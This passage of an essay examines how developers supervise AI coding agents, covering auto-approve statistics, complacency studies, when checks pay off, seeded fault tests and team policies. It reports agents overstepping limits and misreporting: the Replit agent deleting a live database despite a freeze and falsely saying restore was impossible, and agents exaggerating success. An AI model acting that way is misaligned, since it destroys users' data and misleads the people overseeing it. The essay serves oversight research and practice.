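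Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic wrote that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that permit almost as much, such as one allowing every Python command. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all active users with a very broad rule could be 48% or about 24%. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. The figures also don't separate sessions on disposable machines, where bypass mode does little harm, from other sessions.

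The longest runs have grown too. In late September 2025, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen above 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The median turn length hardly changed. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

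*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent records from outside the company. It collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish between January and September 2026, about 69% of them from Claude Code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by late summer. Yet users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and that rate stayed roughly stable. The sample may not be typical, because these developers are early adopters of a logging tool and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

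OpenAI's figures measure how much people delegate, which has grown quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6% by mid-2026. Running many agents at once is still much more common at OpenAI than elsewhere. In one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users elsewhere never had two.

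*Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, covers GitHub Copilot's records of 3.2 million users for the same month. People sent few messages and often left minutes between the end of one turn and the start of the next. They may have spent that time reading the result or doing something unrelated.

Jellyfish Research tried to measure supervision directly, as the share of a turn during which a person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. The measure makes such a difference almost inevitable, because someone who types for two minutes is active for two-thirds of a three-minute turn but 2% of a 100-minute one.

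### Whether more interruptions mean closer watching

Anthropic interprets its February figures as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience. In its account, beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate among experienced users therefore suggests active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

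Experienced users can interrupt a larger share of turns than beginners while interrupting less often per minute of agent work. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute and the beginner interrupts 5% of them, while an experienced user's turns last two minutes and the user interrupts 9%. In 100 minutes of agent work, the beginner interrupts five times and the experienced user 4.5 times on average. These turn lengths are invented, but longer turns give people more time to interrupt. Beginners can also stop an agent by refusing a prompt, which users on full auto-approve cannot do. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising.

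Anthropic presents rising interruptions among customers as a sign of engagement and falling interventions among its staff as a sign of progress. Both interpretations could be right, but only if customers' work needed more intervention and the staff's needed less. Nobody has published the share of turns that go wrong, so we can't tell whether a 9% interruption rate is good. It would be excellent if 10% of turns went wrong but poor if 30% did.

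Corrections after the agent's turn are better evidence that people are still paying attention. Baumann and colleagues found that users responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work, and did so about as often when the agent was writing all the code. The exact figure is uncertain because a model classified the messages, and in a test it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Still, users who object to nearly half of an agent's turns are not accepting its work blindly. But because they respond after the agent has acted, they can't prevent damage such as a command emptying a database.

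Users also cannot rely on the agent to raise problems. In these sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic, however, had found that Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted it.

### Six explanations for the change

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times. Users whose agents do more on their own also seem better able to recover when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of sessions up to April 2026, each prompt from a user whom a model rated as an expert at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

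But experience hardly changes how much trust people report. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 code reviewers how much they would initially trust pull requests written by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9% said they would trust the AI's less, and the gap in trust was only slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more AI-written work. People may come to rely on agents more without trusting them much more.

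Experiments show that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether code reviewers change in a similar way, using the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and latest reviews. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approvals of human-written ones in the same projects fell.

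Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. However, reviewers have less to say about better code, so improving agents would produce the same pattern, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Awan used the same dataset and found that reviews also became less detailed and more permissive in projects without agents. The two studies disagree about speed as well. Awan found that reviews got faster, while Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

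Some people loosen supervision for convenience, to get on with their work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, and another approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Convenience could also help explain why newcomers to Claude Code ran a fifth of their sessions on full auto-approve, before they had much chance to learn whether they could trust the agent.

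Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns jumped above 150 minutes soon after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range. People seem to test a new model's limits and then return to roughly their old habits. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, the longest turns grew smoothly across earlier releases, which suggests that capability alone was not driving the growth. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of how much freedom people give agents. One agent Jellyfish examined ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

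When Anthropic collected its February data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so nearly any change a user made would loosen supervision. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, so a lack of approval prompts no longer shows that the user chose to turn them off.

Changes in the mix of users and tasks may explain some of the apparent effect of experience. The February figures on experience cover people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Reaching 750 sessions by mid-February required an average of about five a day, so the most experienced group contains only very heavy users, who may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly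 doubled to about 20%.

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The companies' own records could show how much each contributes:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it matters |
|---|---|
| Earned trust | People loosen supervision after clean runs and tighten it after a failure |
| Fatigue | Approvals get quicker during a long session and slow down after a break, whatever the agent's record |
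| Convenience | People loosen supervision when prompts are frequent or a deadline is near |
| Better models | Beginners and experienced users loosen supervision together when a new model arrives |
| Changed defaults | Behaviour jumps on the day of the change, mainly among people who never adjust settings |
| Changing mix | The trend shrinks when researchers follow the same people on similar tasks |

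Many people moved to auto mode in the August 14 change without choosing it, so researchers can use the change to test the effect of defaults. To test whether users' trust was earned, researchers would also need to know which runs failed, and usage records often don't include that.

### Trust that matches the agent

Loosening supervision is justified when the agent is reliable enough for the work, whatever the user's reason for loosening it. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) provided the standard vocabulary for this, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is what a person does, so auto-approve rates measure reliance.

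Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little turn down useful help. Lee and See called these errors misuse and disuse. A developer who reads every line of a throwaway prototype may be as poorly calibrated as one who reads none of the code that handles payments.

Calibration also has to be fine-grained. Lee and See used *resolution* for how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's capability, and *specificity* for whether that trust varies by function and over time. Suppose the online shop's agent gets page layouts right 99% of the time and refund rules 80% of the time. A developer who trusts it "about 90%" with everything is close to right on average, but trusts it too little with layouts and too much with refunds. With good specificity, the developer would let layout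 changes through, read refund changes closely, and be warier for a while after a model update.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on its performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers had in mind. Developers can't see much of a coding agent's process, and its written reasoning can mislead them. They therefore depend heavily on its past performance, but a good record can make them complacent.

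### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They had 24 people operate a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to spot the faults the system missed.

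For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People with the constant system caught 33% of the faults it missed, while those with the variable system caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, 16 people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the system's failures well whether or not its reliability varied.

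The combination of consistent behaviour and competing work led people to stop looking. The same may happen with coding agents, but faults in code may be harder to spot than a faulty gauge, even on a careful reading. The simulator's system also failed several times an hour, so people supervising an agent that fails once a month get far fewer reminders to check it.

Looking less often isn't always a mistake, so it helps to work out how much checking a task requires.

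### When a check is worth its cost

A check costs time on every run and saves something only when the run has failed and the person notices. It pays on average when:

failure rate > cost of a check ÷ (catch rate × loss)

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, and the damage from a serious fault that gets through takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to repair. If a reviewer catches 90% of faults, checking saves time on average when the failure rate, the share of runs with a serious fault, is above 2 ÷ (0.9 × 2,400), or about 0.09% (one run in 1,100). If a reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about 0.61%, or one run in 160.

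The weaker reviewer therefore has less reason to check. If 0.3% of runs fail, each 2-minute check saves the good reviewer an average of 6.5 minutes and the weak reviewer about 1 minute. The weak reviewer could stop checking, but because so much is at stake, it makes more sense to improve the check, for instance with prompts that show an action's consequences.

People have to estimate an agent's failure rate from experience. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

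To be that confident that the failure rate is below the threshold, the good reviewer needs about 3,240 clean runs and the weak one about 490. Much less evidence is needed when the loss is smaller. The examples below assume a 2-minute check that catches 90% of faults, and the losses in them are invented.

| Work in the shop | Loss if a fault gets through | Checking pays above this failure rate | Clean runs needed to stop checking |
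|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the page footer | 20 minutes | 11% | 27 |
| Ordinary bug fix | 4 hours | 0.93% | 324 |
| Change to customer data | 40 hours | 0.09% | 3,240 |

At ten runs a day, a developer could stop checking footer changes in the first week and ordinary fixes after about six weeks. They would have to keep checking changes to customer data for more than a year, and the inspections alone would take 108 hours. One person's experience can therefore justify looser supervision when mistakes are minor and easy to fix, but hardly ever when they are serious.

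The weak reviewer's 490 runs may also be too few. Both counts assume that every failure eventually comes to light, as it would if the agent emptied the shop's database. A subtle security hole may stay hidden unless the review finds it, and someone who catches 13.6% of faults will usually have a clean record even with an unreliable agent. After *n* such reviews, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ (*n* × catch rate). When that limit equals the threshold for checking, the catch rate cancels out:

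clean runs needed = 3 × loss ÷ cost of a check

With these numbers, either reviewer needs 3 × 2,400 ÷ 2, or 3,600, runs to justify trust, so a poor reviewer cannot justify it any sooner.

### Why a clean record can mislead

Only inspected runs count towards these totals. If the shop's developer has run 1,000 tasks and inspected 100, all of them clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 clean inspections would give. It could be higher if the developer mostly inspected easy tasks. People who stop checking would have no warning if the agent got worse. Continuing to inspect a random one run in ten would take far less work than checking everything and still provide some evidence.

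Unchecked work can look better than it is. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote virtually all the code, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. They note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents and 0.15 in the jointly written code. Different kinds of projects may account for some of that gap, and one rule about build settings produced a third of all the scanner's findings. Even so, a developer who judges the agent by whether the program runs would miss such weaknesses.

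Agents can also report success they haven't achieved. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found that agents exaggerated their success in 1.8% of the same collection of sessions. That is about twice the threshold for an ordinary bug fix in the shop. Not every exaggerated report wastes four hours, but at this rate a quick check of the agent's claims still seems worthwhile.

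A record of clean runs comes from a particular model, product and kind of work, and a newer model may fail less often overall but in unfamiliar ways. Jellyfish Research's records covered two versions of Opus within about two months. At ten runs a day, 3,240 inspections would take about 11 months and span several such versions. The old record is still useful as a starting estimate, but after an update it makes sense to check more closely again for a time, especially on high-stakes work.

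Harder tasks weaken the evidence in the same way. A year of ten-minute fixes without errors is weak evidence that an agent can handle a task that would take a person all day. The Codex figures suggest that many people have moved from short tasks to day-long ones within months.

The calculation is least useful for irreversible actions. It works only if the developer can estimate the loss and absorb it, so that many small savings make up for an occasional large loss. The shop could survive losing 40 hours, but it might not survive leaking its customers' card details, however many minutes it had saved. For these actions, limiting what the agent can access is better than estimating how often it fails. The calculation also fails for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can wait until people have stopped checking.

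### Whether supervisors keep their skills

The catch rate in these calculations can also fall if people lose the knowledge they need to recognise a fault. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 12 of 21 experienced users of agents were concerned that their understanding of the codebase would erode. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. An AI code review company sponsored that survey, and confidence is only a rough guide to understanding.

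In experiments, people have learned less when AI did the work. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, so an agent that does more of the work might widen the gap.

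Both studies concern skills that people had not yet acquired. Bainbridge also warned that experts could lose skills they already had, and the best-known recent evidence for that comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations done without it. In the three months after, that rate fell to 22.4%. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so other changes could have contributed. The result also may not apply to developers, whose work is quite unlike watching a video for abnormal tissue.

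How much losing skill would matter depends on how skilled a person is to begin with. In Anthropic's session data, intermediate users did almost as well as experts, so an expert who gets slightly rusty may supervise nearly as well as before. A beginner who never reaches the intermediate level is worse off. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

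Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team that builds it says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Large programs were too big for any one person to understand long before agents existed, but someone had usually written each part by hand and could explain it. A team that no longer has someone who can explain each part relies more on its tests and automated reviewers.

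Regular practice without automation appears to help. In a 1996 follow-up to the flight simulator experiments, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had some participants monitor the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes midway through the work. When the automatic system took over again, those participants caught more of its failures than people who had never taken the gauges back. The break from automation restored their attention within a single experiment, but this doesn't show that practice preserves skill over years. How people use AI also matters. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who handed over the coding.

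The shop's developer could fix one bug a week by hand, preferably in code where a mistake would cause a large loss. Suppose this takes an extra hour a week and keeps the share of the agent's failures that the developer catches at 90% instead of letting it fall to 60%. If the agent fails in 0.2% of its 50 weekly runs and each missed failure wastes 40 hours, the practice saves an average of 50 × 0.002 × 0.3 × 2,400 minutes, or 72 minutes a week. If the agent failed half as often, the saving would be 36 minutes, and better supervision alone would no longer justify the extra hour.

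## Testing whether supervision works

A check's value depends on the share of faults it catches. Few teams know that share, and asking people is a poor way to find out. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent fault that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident.

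Some people ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and others misread the evidence they had. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate how attentive people feel, what they visibly do, and whether they find the fault, since a team can do well on the first two and still miss the fault.

### What a team's own records show

Most teams already have records of what people do, or could start keeping them.

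| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Whether people ever refuse a request | Whether they refuse the right ones |
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slower person was reading |
| Interruptions | Whether people step in during runs | How many runs needed it |
| Changes merged without review | Code with no recorded check by a colleague | Whether the recorded checks were careful |
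| Audited action logs | What agents did, including actions that left no trace in the code | Effects hidden behind a command's name |
| Incidents | Harm that got past every check | Harm nobody has noticed |

Time per decision is most useful for identifying requests that were approved unread. At an ordinary reading speed, a 40-word request takes about ten seconds to read, so an approval after one second almost certainly means that nobody read it. An approval after five minutes may only mean that the developer was away. The share of risky requests approved very quickly is therefore more informative than the average decision time.

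*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also advises tracking approvals per hour and how often people overrule the system. Approvals per hour show whether careful checking is possible. Someone who answers 60 requests an hour can spend an average of at most one minute on each, even if they do no other work.

An auditor reads a sample of logged actions and checks whether the user's request covered each one. The sample should be random, because a sample of only the actions that an automatic reviewer flagged would leave out any that the reviewer missed. In the online shop, the auditor would also have to open the test script, since the log may show only `npm test`.

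Incident counts leave out harm that nobody has found. Zhong and colleagues examined when users became aware of the harm in their reports of file misuse. Where this was known, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware, with the report coming from a security researcher. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

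When several checks work in sequence, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring how reliably the whole chain catches problems, accounting for gaps in the automatic monitor's coverage, its errors and the errors of human reviewers. If the monitor covers 90% of harmful actions and flags 80% of those, and a person stops 70% of the flagged ones, the chain stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of all harmful actions, while a test of the human reviewers alone would give 70%.

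### Planting harmless faults

In a seeded test, someone plants fake faults among the real work to measure directly what share of them the supervisor catches. Reid and colleagues recommend adding these to approval requests. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same method in an artificial environment, but a team can run it on its own work.

The shop could do this in four steps:

1. **Write varied seeds.** One might be a permission prompt to delete the shared database, and another a code change that gives the $50 discount only to orders above $50. Some should pass the automated tests, since people already notice failures that the tests announce.
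2. **Make them harmless.** The prompt shows a dangerous command, but approving it runs nothing. The faulty change sits on a branch that nobody can merge.
3. **Mix them into ordinary work.** Developers know that tests happen, but not when.
4. **Reveal the answer.** After each decision, the developer learns that it was a test and what the fault was.

The team should also plant a few requests that look alarming but are legitimate, so that it can count false alarms too.

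Test results shouldn't count in anyone's performance review. A developer who expects to be punished for missing a planted request has a reason to refuse anything unusual, or to learn how planted requests differ from real ones instead of examining each request carefully.

### Lessons from airport screening

Airports have used this method for years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags, a technique called threat image projection. The screener finds out immediately that the threat was fictional, and the system records whether they spotted it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

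Some evidence suggests that the projected threats improve screening as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, but the paper's own laboratory experiments also found a benefit. Students searching for rare letters found more of the real targets when extra ones were planted, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier experiments with a similar method did find an increase in false alarms.

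When all the planted targets were one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other rare one. If the same holds for permission prompts, a team that plants only deletion commands will get better at noticing deletions, but not a script that uploads customer records. Feedback after each planted target also improved accuracy, which is a good reason to reveal the answers.

Scores from planted threats are probably too high. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Screeners at the airport had found 88% of the projected threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this overstates how many real ones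 they would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but a high score on projected images doesn't guarantee a high score elsewhere.

Planting faults frequently also inflates the score, because people miss fewer faults when faults are common. One planted fault per developer per week gives a more accurate score than 20 in one afternoon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting test cases among breast scans did no better than having two people check each image, so a second reviewer may be a better use of time for the shop's few payment changes.

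An organisation under test can also get its own records wrong. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that airports had sent incomplete projection data to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) every year from 2009 to 2014. It also found that one TSA covert testing programme, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints, had reported pass rates that were probably higher than screeners' real performance. The TSA then hired a contractor to run independent tests. A small team could have someone from another team write the seeds and record the results.

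After years of testing, covert tests by the department's inspector general still found deficiencies in screener performance in 2017, according to a 2019 GAO review.

### What 30 tests can tell a small team

Suppose the shop's five developers each see six seeds over six weeks and together catch 4 of the 30. The catch rate is 4 ÷ 30, or 13%, but another 30 seeds might easily have produced 2 catches or 7. A 95% interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is:

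interval = [*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.133), *n* is the number of seeds (30), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 5% to 30%. Adding more seeds narrows this range slowly.

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 13% | 2% to 47% |
| 4 of 30 | 13% | 5% to 30% |
| 16 of 120 | 13% | 8% to 21% |
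| 143 of 1,053 | 14% | 12% to 16% |

The interval assumes that the seeds are independent and equally hard. If one developer sees most of them, or they are all variations on one fault, the real uncertainty is larger.

A small team therefore can't use these tests to rank its members. A developer who catches three of six seeds may be no better than one who catches one. The team also can't detect modest improvements. If the score rises from 4 of 30 to 7 of 30 with new prompts, the difference could easily be chance.

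Ten seeded faults may still be enough to show a team that its supervision is much worse than it believes. Developers who catch 90% of faults would miss four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so four misses are strong evidence that the true rate is lower. Confirming that supervision works well takes more tests, because a team that catches all ten could still be missing about a quarter of all faults.

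Changing the process is usually the most useful response to a bad score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists options for systems whose performance declines, including giving the agent a narrower job, adding a fixed automatic check, and having people review more. If the developers keep approving commands that would delete the shared database, removing the agent's access to it will help more than telling the developers to concentrate.

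### The Replit database deletion

The loss of a live database in July 2025 shows what can happen when nobody has tested a safeguard. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was making an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

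The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and the restore worked. Lemkin also posted the agent's explanation of why it had run the command. That explanation deserves the same caution, because the model generated it afterwards and it is not a record of what happened.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without it changing anything.

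| Supervision step | What Lemkin planned | What took place | What would have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | A freeze on all changes | The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to live data | A separate development database |
| Approving actions | The agent asks before any change | The command ran without his approval | A block enforced by the software |
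| Watching the run | Working alongside the agent | He learned of the deletion after it had happened | Little, since one command did the damage |
| Recovering | Restoring an earlier version | The agent wrongly told him this was impossible | A restore he had already practised |

Separate databases would have protected the live records even if every other step had failed. The earlier steps depended on the agent following an instruction, and Lemkin could have safely tested whether it would. A user can ask the agent to change a dummy record during a freeze, and if the change goes through, the freeze isn't working.

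### A team policy

Developers who want to delegate more ask for protections like those Lemkin lacked. One respondent to Wu and colleagues' survey wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible". Of the 175 answers about what would justify more autonomy, 35% included a request to see what the agent does and why, 34% a request for limits on what it can do, and 19% a request for ways to contain or undo mistakes.

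These are preferences, and developers don't necessarily act on them. In the same survey, those who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use any of the safeguards that Wu and colleagues asked about. For many kinds of work, they were also more likely to approve actions without close review. A team lead therefore can't assume that the people who delegate most are protecting themselves, which is a strong argument for agreeing on rules as a team. The shop's might look like this:

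| Agent action | Rule | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit project files, run tests on a disposable database | Runs freely | Restore the files from version history |
| Install a package, contact a new outside service | The developer approves | Remove the package; nobody can recall data already sent |
| Release code that affects payments, logins or customer data | A second person approves | Return to the previous release |
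| Change the live database | A second person approves, after a fresh backup | Restore the backup |
| Read card details or passwords, delete backups, switch off logging | Forbidden | Often impossible |

The software needs to enforce the last row. The agent should have no password that opens the card data and no account that can delete a backup. A sentence in the project's instruction file can't enforce these limits, but sandboxes and deny rules can do much of it.

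An approval request should arrive while the answer can still change the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the request state what is at stake, list the options, give a recommendation, explain why the system can't decide alone, and end with a question the person can answer in one line. Salerno and colleagues would add whether and how the action can be undone. They also want people to be able to reject a whole approach instead of a single command.

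Each developer can read the log of their own runs before opening a pull request. Once a month, a colleague who did not supervise those runs can audit 50 random actions and every change to the live database. The logs need to be stored where the agents can't edit them, and the colleague needs time set aside to read them.

Version history alone isn't enough to undo an agent's work. Zhong and colleagues point out that it misses files outside the project and files developers have told it to ignore, and that an agent can delete the history itself. Their experimental file system holds every change in a temporary area until the user accepts it. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect on files. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the change stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject it. The system protects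 only files, so the shop also needs database backups, and someone should practise restoring one every few months.

The shop can loosen the policy one row at a time. It might let agents install packages from an approved list without asking, once it can see every installation in the log and remove any package quickly. A good record on package installations would not justify relaxing the rule for the live database.

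### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. They also include systems used for purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control.

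Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
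- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures for high-risk AI systems to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to watch every action or to catch a minimum share of errors.

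Ordinary use of a coding agent usually falls outside Article 14, because tasks like fixing a tax bug in an online shop are not among the listed high-risk purposes. Article 14 can still apply to the software the agent writes. If the shop built a tool to rank job applicants, the tool would probably be high-risk whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A general-purpose agent could also count as high-risk if a manager asked it to screen the applicants directly. A company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties as well.

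The Act originally applied these requirements to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that may be covered should plan around the later dates but confirm them in the current text of the law.

### Whether the overseer can be responsible

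Naming someone as an overseer doesn't give them control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's account the human absorbs the damage and protects the technology and its makers. A developer who has to approve 300 commands a day, each shown as a single line, could be in that position.

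Ben Green (2022) studied 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies make faulty systems look safe and shift blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. He wants institutions to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they rely on it. A seeded test is one way for a team to produce such evidence.

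The main counterargument is that people can be responsible for actions they don't watch. Otherwise, they could avoid responsibility by not watching. Managers answer for work they never see, because they choose whom to trust, with what, and under which limits. Similarly, a developer who gives an agent the password to a live database has made a decision, no matter how fast the agent then acts.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions. It is fair to hold people responsible for a choice if they had the information, time and authority to choose differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to approvals. If an agent does something irreversible before asking for approval, the person has only been notified and has no control over the outcome.

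If the shop's test script empties the shared database, the developer who approved `npm test` shouldn't get most of the blame, because the prompt didn't show the danger. Whoever connected the tests to that database had a real choice, and so did a team lead who knew that the developers had caught 4 of 30 planted faults and still relied on them to catch later faults.
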